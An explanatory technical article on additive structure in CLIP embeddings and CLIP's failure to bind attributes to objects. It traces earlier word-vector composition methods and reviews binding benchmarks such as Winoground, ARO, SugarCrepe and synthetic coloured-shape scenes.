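# Additive structure in CLIP embeddings and why CLIP behaves like a bag of words

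## What is CLIP, and what does it mean to call it a bag of words?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021 for matching pictures with text. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's embedding points in a direction more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other pictures' captions. CLIP is called a dual encoder because the two encoders process their inputs separately and only their outputs are compared.

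A bag of words, a much older idea from text processing, is a record of which words a document contains, without their order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, applied the phrase to CLIP and several related models, which often failed to prefer a correct caption over one with the same words in the wrong places. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but Not Uni-modally*, use it more broadly, for any tendency to treat an input, whether text or image, as an unordered set of concepts.

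### Two encoders and one score

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). For the image encoder, they tried a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, and a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and combines information across them at each layer. The text encoder is also a transformer, and its output at the end-of-caption marker represents the whole caption. CLIP then maps each encoder's output into a shared space with a linear projection and scales the resulting vector to length one.

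CLIP scores a picture and a caption by their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For vectors of length one, cosine similarity equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. CLIP compares the caption and the picture only through this score. It never compares the word "red" with the region of the picture where the cube stands, so anything that should affect the score must already be in both vectors, in a form that changes their dot product.

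This simplicity makes CLIP easy to use. In zero-shot classification, a user writes one short text per class ("A photo of a dog", "A photo of a cat"), embeds the texts, and assigns a picture to the class whose text scores highest, without any training on labelled examples. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on the collection's 1.28 million labelled images. In retrieval, a search engine embeds every picture in a collection once, stores the vectors, and ranks them by their similarity to the embedding of a query. The image encoder can also be used without the text encoder, as the visual front end of a larger model, usually one that answers questions about pictures in prose.

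### The contrastive loss

Training goes through the data in batches. From a batch of $N$ pairs the encoders produce image embeddings $u_1, \dots, u_N$ and text embeddings $v_1, \dots, v_N$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ come from the same pair. Every image meets every caption, which gives $N^2$ similarities: $N$ for true pairs and $N^2 - N$ for mismatched ones. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

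$$
L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{\,u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\,u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].
$$

Here $u_i\cdot v_i$ is the cosine similarity of the $i$-th image with its own caption. The left-hand fraction compares it with the similarities of the same image to all $N$ captions in the batch, and can be read as the probability that the model gives to the true caption. The right-hand fraction does the same for each caption over all $N$ images, which is why the loss is called "symmetric". The negative logarithm of a probability is 0 when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0, so $L$ is small when the model gives true pairs high probability in both directions. The factor $1/2N$ averages over the pairs and the two directions.

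The temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the probabilities. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07, let training adjust it, and kept it from falling below 0.01. At 0.07, a caption whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the probability. At 0.01, it gets about 22,000 times the probability, so a small difference in cosine similarity can decide the match.

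The batches were very large, with $N$ = 32,768, so each true caption competed with 32,767 others. Whether recording who has which attribute helps the encoders match images to captions depends on what those other captions look like. The formula does not refer to word order. Radford and colleagues arrived at this objective by way of a bag of words. They found that a transformer that predicted the exact words of each caption learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words the caption contained. Replacing prediction with the contrastive comparison brought a further fourfold gain in efficiency. Their outline of the training code lists a continuous bag of words, an encoder that pools word vectors without regard to order, as an alternative to the text transformer. The text encoder they describe for CLIP is a transformer that takes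 in words in sequence and could therefore use their order, so the label "bag of words" refers to how CLIP behaves after training.

### Binding, and the difference between concepts and objects

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains four concepts, which are red, blue, cube and sphere. Binding means representing which attribute belongs to which object, here red to the cube and blue to the sphere. The caption "a blue cube and a red sphere" has the same words and concepts as the correct caption, but it is false. It is a swapped caption, meaning one in which two attributes, objects or roles have changed places.

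Relations raise the same difficulty, because a model has to tell which thing plays which role. "The horse eats the grass" and "the grass eats the horse" name the same two things and the same act, and differ only in who does the eating. Yuksekgonul and colleagues test roles and attributes separately. One of their attribute items contrasts "the crouched cat and the open door" with "the open cat and the crouched door". With everyday sentences like these, a model can reject a crouched door or grass that eats a horse as improbable without using the picture. One reason to test binding on coloured shapes instead is that a blue cube is as plausible as a red one.

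Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, give exact definitions. They describe an object by one value for each of several factors, a factor being a dimension of variation such as colour or shape. Let $s(x, q)$ be the cosine similarity between the embedding of a picture $x$ and the embedding of a query $q$, such as "red" or "red cube". A model recognises concepts if, for every scene and every factor,

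$$
\min_{q\ \text{present}} s(x,q) \;>\; \max_{q'\ \text{absent}} s(x,q'),
$$

that is, if even the lowest-scoring value in the picture beats the highest-scoring value not in it. Object recognition is the same inequality with whole combinations in place of single values. Binding, in their definition, requires both. For the picture of the red cube and the blue sphere the conditions come to this:

| | Queries that must score higher | Queries that must score lower |
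|---|---|---|
| Concept recognition, colour | red, blue | green, yellow |
| Concept recognition, shape | cube, sphere | cylinder |
| Object recognition | red cube, blue sphere | blue cube, red sphere, green cube, red cylinder |

"Green cube" and "red cylinder" are easy to exclude because each contains a concept that the picture lacks. "Blue cube" and "red sphere" are harder because the picture contains both of their concepts, so a model that only checks which concepts are present can't rule them out. The definitions are all-or-nothing, but experiments measure how often a model gets the ranking right. Koishigarina and colleagues found that CLIP does so hardly more often than chance on swapped captions of synthetic two-object scenes.

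A picture of a single object cannot show whether a model binds colours to shapes. If the only colour is red and the only shape is a cube, the object must be a red cube, so a list of concepts is enough to identify it. ImageNet classification is largely of this type, with one label for each photograph, so a model can score well on it without binding. The same concepts can describe more than one scene once there are two objects that differ in both colour and shape. Two such objects allow two pairings, three allow six, and four allow 24.

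Even when a picture contains several objects, CLIP's bag-of-words behavior shows up only if the wrong pairing is among the candidate captions. If the alternatives to "a red cube and a blue sphere" are captions about dogs and beaches, the word "cube" is enough to find the right one. Ordinary retrieval tests are mostly like this. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of the captions in two standard collections, most models lost little accuracy in matching them to pictures.

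### Three claims under one name

People who call CLIP a bag of words may mean that it ignores word order, that it ignores which attribute goes with which object, or that its embeddings are sums of simpler vectors. These claims are related, but none implies the others, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

Word order is a property of the text alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues test sensitivity to it by offering a model a caption and four rearrangements of it. For example, one rearrangement of "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" is "scene with remarkable a ball blue a green behind chair". A model could learn to reject scrambled captions and still fail on binding, since a swapped caption is as well-formed as the original. A model could also bind correctly while ignoring some changes in word order. "A blue sphere and a red cube" means the same as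 "a red cube and a blue sphere", so a model with perfect binding should give the two captions nearly the same score.

The claim about attributes and objects also applies to images, which have no word order to ignore. The claim must also specify where the pairing is missing. A linear probe (a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings) may recover the colour of the cube from an image embedding even though the embedding's cosine similarity with a caption does not reflect that pairing. Uselis and colleagues call it uni-modal binding when a probe succeeds within images or within text, and cross-modal binding when the image-text score itself ranks the right objects first. Koishigarina and colleagues locate CLIP's failure in the cross-modal comparison.

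The consequences of additive embeddings depend on what the added vectors represent. Uselis and colleagues distinguish two levels. At the upper level, the embedding of a scene is approximately the vector for "red cube" plus the vector for "blue sphere". If "red cube" has its own vector, this sum loses nothing, because a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere is a sum of different vectors and generally has a different embedding. At the lower level, the vector for "red cube" is itself approximately a vector for red plus a vector for cube. If that held exactly, both scenes would have the same embedding, red plus blue plus cube plus sphere, and the pairing of colors with shapes would be lost. Only this lower-level sum is a bag of concepts. It holds only approximately in real embeddings, so the remainder, which may be small, may still encode the pairing.

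### Encoders in use in 2025 and 2026

The original CLIP, from January 2021, is still in use. The model card for OpenAI's *clip-vit-large-patch14*, the version with the largest of the first Vision Transformers, shows 6.4 million downloads in a month, while a list of CLIP-type models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, shows 28.8 million. Neither count is dated, but even the lower one is large for a model of that age. The list also includes descendants of CLIP for specialized fields, such as BiomedCLIP for biomedical images and FashionCLIP for clothing.

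Newer general-purpose families, such as Google's SigLIP and Meta's MetaCLIP 2 (2025), keep the dual-encoder design. SigLIP replaces the loss that compares all captions in a batch with one another with a separate sigmoid loss for each image-caption pair (*Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, 2026). Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that the new version outperforms the original at every model size in zero-shot classification, in retrieval and as a source of visual features for larger models.

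Many current systems use image encoders from these families. *Scope* (2025) describes contrastive encoders as the most popular choice in models that combine vision and language. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from the published SigLIP 2 weights and trains them further (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025), and Google's Gemma 3 has a SigLIP-style encoder (*Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2026).

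The most systematic comparison is *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which joined 70 image encoders to three small language models and ranked the 210 combinations by their average score on eleven benchmarks. The top 46 combinations all used encoders trained with captions. A SigLIP 2 model came first with 54.97 points. OpenAI's CLIP, with the same language model, came 25th with 49.76, ahead of many encoders several years newer.

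In these systems, the language model usually receives a separate vector for each patch or small group of patches, not the single embedding that CLIP compares with a caption. Binding failures in the single embedding therefore directly affect classification and retrieval, but they matter for the larger models only to the extent that the patch vectors have the same failures.

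## How did earlier word-vector models combine meanings, and what did adding vectors lose?

Long before CLIP, researchers represented each word as a vector. To represent a phrase or sentence, they combined the vectors of its words, usually by averaging them. Under cosine similarity, averaging is equivalent to adding, because dividing the sum by the number of words does not change its direction.

### Word vectors from neighbouring words

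Distributional semantics relies on the observation that words with similar meanings occur near similar words. "Boat" and "ship" both occur near "sail", "sea" and "sailor", so a program can detect that they are similar by counting neighbouring words. Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, built vectors of this kind from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts. For each target word, they looked at the five words on either side of every occurrence and recorded one number for each of 2,000 common context words. This number is the probability of the context word appearing near the target word, divided by the context word's overall probability. A value of 1 means that the two words occur together as often as chance would predict.

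They explain the two simplest ways of combining such vectors with an invented example that has only five context words and plain counts:

| | animal | stable | village | gallop | jockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| run | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| horse + run | 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| horse × run | 0 | 48 | 8 | 40 | 0 |

Addition pools the contexts of both words. Multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate keeps only the contexts they share, which selects the parts of each word's meaning that are relevant to the other. But a zero in either vector makes the product zero in that coordinate, so the other word's value there is lost, as happens here with "jockey".

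Neither addition nor elementwise multiplication depends on word order. Since $u+v=v+u$ and $u_iv_i=v_iu_i$, "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" get the same vector under either rule, as do any two sentences with the same words. Mitchell and Lapata call both rules "bag of words" models.

One remedy they consider is to give the words different weights, as in $\alpha u+\beta v$. With one weight for subjects and another for objects, the two sentences about John and Mary get different vectors. But these weights don't distinguish the correct caption for a red cube and a blue sphere from the one with the colors swapped. If every adjective has weight $\alpha$ and every noun weight $\beta$, both captions sum to $\alpha(\text{red}+\text{blue})+\beta(\text{cube}+\text{sphere})$.

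### Addition and multiplication against human ratings

Mitchell and Lapata based their comparison of the rules on an example from the psychologist Walter Kintsch. "Ran" is close to "galloped" in "the horse ran" but close to "dissolved" in "the color ran", and a good rule should reflect the difference. They built 120 items from 15 verbs, each with four nouns and two alternative verbs. For example, "the fire glowed" is more similar to "the fire burned" than to "the fire beamed", but "the face glowed" is more similar to "the face beamed" than to "the face burned". Forty-nine native speakers rated the similarity of the sentence pairs from 1 to 7. Each rule's score was the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and these ratings.

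Addition scored 0.04, no better than using the verb's vector alone, which scored 0.08. Multiplication scored 0.17 and a mixture of both rules scored 0.19, but the difference between these two was not statistically significant. All of these scores were far below the agreement among the raters, which was 0.40. The average similarities suggest why addition did poorly. With the verb alone, the fitting and unfitting alternatives had similarities of 0.27 and 0.26. Adding the noun to both sides of the comparison raised both to 0.59, which made the sentences look more alike but did not help distinguish the fitting verb from the unfitting one. Multiplication separated them more, with similarities of 0.42 and 0.28.

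A larger study followed. Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, collected ratings from 204 people for pairs of two-word phrases, 108 pairs for each of three grammatical types. The pairs ranged from near-synonyms ("vast amount" and "large quantity") to unrelated phrases ("practical difficulty" and "cold air"). The correlations with the ratings were:

| Phrase vector | Adjective–noun | Noun–noun | Verb–object |
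|---|---|---|---|
| Main word only | .43 | .17 | .24 |
| Addition | .36 | .39 | .30 |
| Weighted addition | .44 | .41 | .34 |
| Multiplication | .46 | .49 | .37 |
| Agreement among raters | .52 | .49 | .55 |

Multiplication again did best of these, but the ranking depends on the word vectors. When Mitchell and Lapata replaced the neighbour counts with vectors from a topic model, which describe a word by its probability under each of 100 topics, addition beat multiplication on adjective–noun phrases (.37 against .25) and verb–object phrases (.40 against .34), and the two tied on noun–noun phrases. Most entries in a topic vector are close to zero, and multiplying such vectors destroys the information in them. Both tests also depend little on word order. A rule can tell "vast amount" from "cold air" without knowing which word came first, so ignoring order does not lower its score.

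### word2vec and its analogies

In 2013 a group at Google released word2vec, a family of models that learn word vectors by predicting words instead of counting them. Its best-known version, skip-gram, adjusts the vectors so that each word's vector predicts the words around it. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, report that these vectors can be meaningfully added and subtracted. For example, the vector for "Madrid" minus the vector for "Spain" plus the vector for "France" is closer to the vector for "Paris" than to that of any other word.

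They measured this with a standard set of analogy questions, some about meaning, such as matching countries to their capitals, and some about grammar ("quick" is to "quickly" as "slow" is to what?). Models with 300-dimensional vectors, trained on a billion words of news, got up to 61% of them right. The scoring excludes the question's three words as possible answers, which raises accuracy because the computed point can lie close to one of them. Larger vectors also improved accuracy in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), where doubling the dimension from 300 to 600 raised a skip-gram model's score from 49.2% to 55.5% with the same 783 million training words.

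Adding two word vectors can also combine their meanings. Mikolov and colleagues found that "koruna" was nearest to "Czech" plus "currency", and "Hanoi" was nearest to "Vietnam" plus "capital". For "Russian" plus "river", "Moscow" was nearest and "Volga River" was second. They also noted that word vectors ignore word order and cannot express idioms. For example, the meanings of "air" and "Canada" don't combine to give the airline Air Canada. To handle idioms, they treated each frequent phrase as a single word with its own vector. This doesn't capture word order in general, and it can't cover phrases too rare to have been counted.

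### Why the vectors add

Nothing in skip-gram training asks for vectors that add. The reason they do lies in the formula that turns vectors into probabilities. Skip-gram gives each word $c$ a vector $u_c$ for its role as predictor and each word $w$ a vector $v_w$ for its role as the thing predicted, and sets

$$
p(w\mid c)=\frac{e^{\,u_c\cdot v_w}}{Z_c},
$$

where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Models of this form are called log-linear, because the logarithm of the probability is a dot product plus a constant. Multiplying the predictions of two words $a$ and $b$ adds their exponents:

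$$
p(w\mid a)\,p(w\mid b)=\frac{e^{\,(u_a+u_b)\cdot v_w}}{Z_aZ_b}.
$$

Adding two word vectors corresponds to multiplying their predictions. Mikolov and colleagues compare the product to a logical AND, since a word scores well only if it has a reasonable probability under both predictions. Suppose "Russian" predicts "Volga", "Moscow" and "bank" with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and "river" predicts them with 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The products are 0.09, 0.06 and 0.06, so "Volga" ranks first, although it was first in neither prediction. Adding the probabilities instead would rank it last.

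This does not yet explain why the product should be the right prediction for the two words together. Gittens, Achlioptas and Mahoney (2017), in *Skip-Gram*, supply the missing step. They assume that $a$ and $b$ occur independently of each other once the neighbouring word $w$ is given. Bayes' rule then yields

$$
p(w\mid a,b)\;\propto\;\frac{p(w\mid a)\,p(w\mid b)}{p(w)}.
$$

If every word in the vocabulary is equally frequent, $p(w)$ is a constant and drops out, and the prediction from $a$ and $b$ together is the same as the prediction from a single word with the vector $u_a+u_b$. If the words around "king" have the distribution predicted from "man" and "royal" together, its vector is the sum of theirs. Analogies follow by subtraction. Let $r$ be what distinguishes "man" from "woman" and also "king" from the word we want. Then $u_{man}=u_{woman}+u_r$ and $u_{king}=u_?+u_r$, so $u_?=u_{king}-u_{man}+u_{woman}$.

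Gittens and colleagues admit that the assumption of equal frequencies is false, since a few words such as "the" make up much of any text. Without this assumption, combining the vectors correctly takes a more complicated, non-linear operation. But they point out that the sums in word2vec became more accurate when Mikolov and colleagues discarded many occurrences of the most common words, which brings the frequencies closer together.

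Other derivations make different assumptions. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, model a text as the product of a topic that drifts slowly through the vector space, and assume that word vectors point evenly in all directions. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) objects to a symmetry assumption of this type, because it would give a table of word co-occurrences a much more uniform structure than real tables have. Its own account describes each word by a list of attributes. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, do without both equal frequencies and evenly spread vectors, and keep track of the error instead. They work with pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, which word2vec's dot products approximate up to a constant. Allen (2022), in *Towards a Theoretical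 Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, writes out the case of two words $a$ and $b$ and a context word $c$:

$$
\mathrm{PMI}(\{a,b\},c)=\mathrm{PMI}(a,c)+\mathrm{PMI}(b,c)+\Delta_c,
$$

$$
\Delta_c=\log\frac{p(a,b\mid c)}{p(a\mid c)\,p(b\mid c)}-\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.
$$

This identity holds whenever the probabilities are non-zero. The error $\Delta_c$ is zero if $a$ and $b$ are as strongly associated near $c$ as they are in general. If they occur together three times as often as chance near $c$ but only 1.5 times as often overall, the error is $\log 2$. There is a further error when no single word occurs with exactly the same distribution of surrounding words as the pair.

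Researchers dispute whether these errors are small enough in practice for paraphrasing to explain the analogies. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) argues that Allen and Hospedales offer no systematic evidence that they are, and *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) rejects the paraphrase explanation. The link between products of probabilities and sums of vectors holds either way, and it reappears in CLIP, whose contrastive loss also exponentiates dot products.

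All these derivations treat the two words as an unordered set, $\{a,b\}$. Skip-gram also uses the same probabilities for a neighbour wherever it stands in the window. The theory therefore explains when a sum is a good summary of which words are present, but it cannot justify using the sum to represent who did what, because word order is discarded before the vectors are added.

### Why averaging stayed competitive

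For many purposes the loss hardly mattered. Researchers had used averages of word vectors to grade essays and to judge whether a text is coherent. Mitchell and Lapata remark that such tasks depend more on the gist of a document than on the exact meaning of its sentences. *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification* (Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2015) introduced a "deep averaging network", which averages the word vectors of a text and passes the result through several ordinary network layers. On sentiment analysis and quiz questions, it was competitive with networks that followed the grammar of each sentence, and it took a fraction of the time to train.

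Transformers can use word order, but they can do well on many benchmarks with little use of it. In *Out of Order* (2021), Pham, Bui and colleagues randomly shuffled the words in test sentences given to classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model. On many tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, 75% to 90% of the originally correct predictions stayed the same. A single word is often enough to predict the answer, such as "wonderful" in a film review. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021), Sinha, Jia and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence during pre-training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models still reached high accuracy on many tasks.

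These results reflect the tasks at least as much as the models, as did the results of the retrieval tests in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the captions.

### Matrices and tensor products

Other proposals kept track of roles. One, which Mitchell and Lapata trace to Clark, Coecke and Sadrzadeh, represents a noun as a vector and an adjective as a matrix that turns the noun's vector into the vector of the phrase. Baroni and Zamparelli, whom Vecchi et al. (2016) list among the pioneers of such methods, learned the matrices from a corpus in 2010 by fitting each adjective's matrix to the vectors of phrases that contain it. If $R$ is the matrix for "red" and $B$ the matrix for "blue", the red cube and the blue sphere become $R\,\text{cube}+B\,\text{sphere}$, and the swapped caption becomes $B\,\text{cube}+R\,\text{sphere}$. These vectors are different unless $R$ and $B$ have the same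 effect on the difference between the cube and sphere vectors. However, the matrices are large. With 300-dimensional nouns, every adjective needs 90,000 numbers.

Coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication is a special case in which the matrix has the adjective's vector on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It can therefore also keep the pairing, provided that each adjective multiplies its own noun before the objects are added up. It gives "red cube" and "cube red" the same vector, but that does not matter for this purpose. Addition cannot keep the pairing, because the total is the same whichever vectors are added first.

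Tensor products, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed for binding in 1990, keep every pairwise product of coordinates instead of only the matching ones. The tensor product $u\otimes v$ is a table with the entry $u_iv_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Let red be $(1,0)$ and blue $(0,1)$ in a space of colours, and let cube be $(1,0)$ and sphere $(0,1)$ in a separate space of shapes. The correct caption then gives

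$$
\text{red}\otimes\text{cube}+\text{blue}\otimes\text{sphere}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},
$$

and the swapped caption gives

$$
\text{blue}\otimes\text{cube}+\text{red}\otimes\text{sphere}
=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}
=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.
$$

With the colours in the first two coordinates and the shapes in the last two, addition gives $(1,1,1,1)$ both times. Multiplying a table by the cube's vector recovers the cube's colour. The first table gives $(1,0)$, which is red, and the second gives $(0,1)$, which is blue. The same method can represent relations by tying "John" to the role of lover and "Mary" to that of beloved.

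The tensor product of two 300-dimensional vectors is a table of 90,000 numbers, and a third vector raises that to 27 million. Circular convolution, a later method, compresses the table to the length of the original vectors by summing along its diagonals, but the vectors recovered from it are noisy, and it works best with random vectors. On Mitchell and Lapata's phrase ratings, with vectors built from neighbour counts, tensor products scored .41, .36 and .33 on the three types of phrase, below simple multiplication on each, and circular convolution never exceeded .10. Mitchell and Lapata argue that combining two words so that they can be separated later is a different task from working out what they mean together. The ratings tested only the second task, so they are weak evidence against using tensor products to represent which object has which property.

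However, the tables in the 2 by 2 example don't capture what the two scenes have in common. The scenes share both colours and both shapes, and a search for "red" should find either, but the tables, read as lists of four numbers, are $(1,0,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0. Joining the sum and the table into one longer vector fixes this. The captions become $(1,1,1,1,1,0,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1,1,0,1,1,0)$, with a similarity of 4/6, or about 0.67. The similarity is now high because the captions contain the same colours and shapes, but it stays below 1 because they pair them differently.

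## How often does CLIP fail to tell which attribute belongs to which object?

On photographs, CLIP scores the correct caption higher than one with two attributes swapped about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy is mostly lower when relations are swapped, and it does no better than guessing at telling left from right. It rejects scrambled word order more reliably. These figures depend on how the tests are built, because some wrong captions can be spotted without seeing the picture.

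### Winoground

Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, wrote 400 items by hand. Each item has two pictures and two captions, one for each picture, and the captions contain the same words in a different order. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the embeddings of the pictures and $v_1$ and $v_2$ those of their captions. A model earns the text score on an item if each picture scores higher with its own caption, and the image score if each caption scores higher with its own picture:

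$$
\text{text: } u_1\cdot(v_1-v_2)>0>u_2\cdot(v_1-v_2),\qquad
\text{image: } v_1\cdot(u_1-u_2)>0>v_2\cdot(u_1-u_2).
$$

The group score counts only items that are correct on both the text score and the image score. With random similarities, a model would be correct on a quarter of the items for the text score, a quarter for the image score, and a sixth for the group score.

CLIP did poorly on three small subsets, especially on the image score. On 28 "symbolic" items, it earned the text score 11 times and the image score once, while human raters earned them 27 and 26 times. On 17 items that depend on pragmatics, CLIP earned the text score six times and the image score once. On 23 items whose two pictures come from the same series, it earned the text score twice and the image score never, while humans earned them 22 and 21 times.

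An image score of one in 28 is far below the seven expected from guessing. The formulas suggest that this happens when the two captions have nearly the same embedding, because the same picture will then usually score higher with both captions, which is wrong for one of them. Likewise, if the two pictures have nearly the same embedding, the same caption will score higher with both, which fits the low text score on pictures from the same series. A score below chance on such a test is therefore a sign that the model barely distinguishes the two captions or the two pictures.

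Winoground does not isolate binding well, however. Diwan, Berry and colleagues, in *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022), argued that its items also require abilities such as common-sense reasoning. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that 19.5% of the items need complex reasoning and 12.5% have unusual wording. Winoground also has only 400 items of many kinds, so few of them test any single type of swap.

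### Attributes, relations and word order in ARO

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), which measures each of the three abilities separately. For attributes and relations, they used Visual Genome, a collection of over 100,000 photographs annotated with objects, their attributes and their relations. They kept pairs of objects that each filled at least a quarter of the picture's width and height, and cropped the picture to the smallest box containing both. They wrote the correct caption by putting the annotations into a fixed sentence pattern, and the wrong one by swapping the attributes or the objects. They left out symmetric relations such as "near", because the swapped caption would also be true. The word-order part takes its captions from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30k.

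The CLIP they tested has a small Vision Transformer, ViT-B/32, as its image encoder:

| Part of ARO | Wrong captions | Chance | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes (28,748 cases) | 1, attributes swapped | 50% | 62% |
| Relations (23,937 cases) | 1, objects swapped | 50% | 59% |
| Word order, COCO | 4, scrambled | 20% | 46% |
| Word order, Flickr30k | 4, scrambled | 20% | 59% |

The 59% for relations weights all 48 relations equally, regardless of how many cases each has. "To the left of" and "to the right of" together supply 15,482 of the cases, almost two-thirds, and CLIP scored 49% on both. It averaged 56% on spatial relations and 61% on verbs. Some verbs have only ten or so cases, so their scores are unreliable, but "wearing" has 949. Although the swapped caption for "wearing" typically describes clothes wearing a person, CLIP got 47% of these cases right.

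On word order, CLIP's scores are more than twice the chance level and the highest of the four models compared. CLIP is therefore somewhat sensitive to word order, even though it scored a scrambled caption above the original in over half of the COCO cases. BLIP got 88% on swapped attributes but only 32% on scrambled COCO captions and 37% on scrambled Flickr30k captions, so a model can do well on the first task and poorly on the second. FLAVA reached 4% on COCO and 13% on Flickr30k.

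### Finding the right caption without the picture

Even a dual encoder, which has to score captions against pictures, can reject an implausible caption, such as the one about grass eating a horse, without relying on the picture. Let $\bar u$ be the average of all picture embeddings. The difference between a picture's scores for two captions is

$$
u\cdot(v_1-v_2)=\bar u\cdot(v_1-v_2)+(u-\bar u)\cdot(v_1-v_2).
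$$

The first term on the right is the same for every picture. If training makes ordinary captions point more towards $\bar u$ than odd ones do, this term favours the ordinary caption whatever the picture shows. Such a preference can't earn Winoground's text score by itself, because the model must prefer one caption for the first picture and the other caption for the second. ARO shows each pair of captions with only one picture, so the preference can affect its score.

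*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could pick the correct caption without seeing the image. One model, Vera, rated the captions for plausibility, another rated them for grammar, and each chose the caption it rated higher. These "blind" models matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine out of ten tasks from existing tests, including ARO. The rules that generated the wrong captions had produced implausible sentences, such as "Olives and grapes inside a plate", and ungrammatical ones, such as "Books the looking at people are".

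Their replacement, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 items based on COCO captions. They had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions, such as changing a girl in a pink shirt holding a blue umbrella to a girl in a blue shirt holding a pink umbrella. They then checked the captions by hand and removed any that still fitted the picture. Finally, they calculated how much higher each blind model scored the correct caption than the wrong one, and balanced the items using these differences. For every group of items where the correct caption scored higher by certain amounts, they kept an equally large group where the wrong caption scored higher by the same amounts. This reduced both blind models' accuracy to between 49% and 50%.

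Hsieh and colleagues also applied the older rules to COCO captions to see how much the shortcuts had helped CLIP. The ViT-B/32 model scored 72% on swaps made by the older rules and 63% on SugarCrepe's, while humans scored 100% and 99.5%. Part of CLIP's apparent success on swaps therefore seems to have come from odd wording, but CLIP still scored far below humans when the wording was natural. Cleaner wording did not make every kind of item harder. When one concept in a caption was replaced by another, CLIP scored 76% under the older rules and 81% on SugarCrepe.

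SugarCrepe still contains a different kind of shortcut. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *BindCLIP* that its "add" items form the wrong caption by adding a phrase, which makes it longer. Only 35 of these roughly 2,754 pairs have captions of equal length, so a model can do well on them by favoring shorter captions. The swap items are better evidence about binding because swapping two attributes leaves the words almost unchanged.

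### Scenes of coloured shapes

Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?*, avoided the plausibility problem by using computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, for 24 combinations of shape and colour. For each picture, CLIP chose among five short labels such as "red cube", so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

When a picture contained one object, CLIP chose the correct label in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on which combinations of colour and shape were tested. Other pictures contained two objects that differed in both colour and shape, and two of the four wrong labels combined the colour of one object with the shape of the other. For example, if the picture showed a red cube and a yellow sphere and the correct label was "red cube", these two labels were "red sphere" and "yellow cube". The other two wrong labels were random,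 such as "blue sphere" and "red cylinder". On these pictures, CLIP's accuracy fell to 27% for one group of combinations and 31% for another.

The 20% chance level makes these scores look slightly better than they are. A model that recognised every colour and shape but not their pairing could usually exclude the random labels, guess among the other three, and be right about a third of the time. CLIP scored slightly below that. Only 1.5% of its errors were labels with both the wrong colour and the wrong shape, as expected of a model that recognises concepts without binding them.

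A third group contained only brown cubes and green cylinders, and CLIP scored 7% on it. Random guessing among five labels would score about 20%, so CLIP can consistently prefer the wrong label for a particular pairing. Averaging over many pairings hides this.

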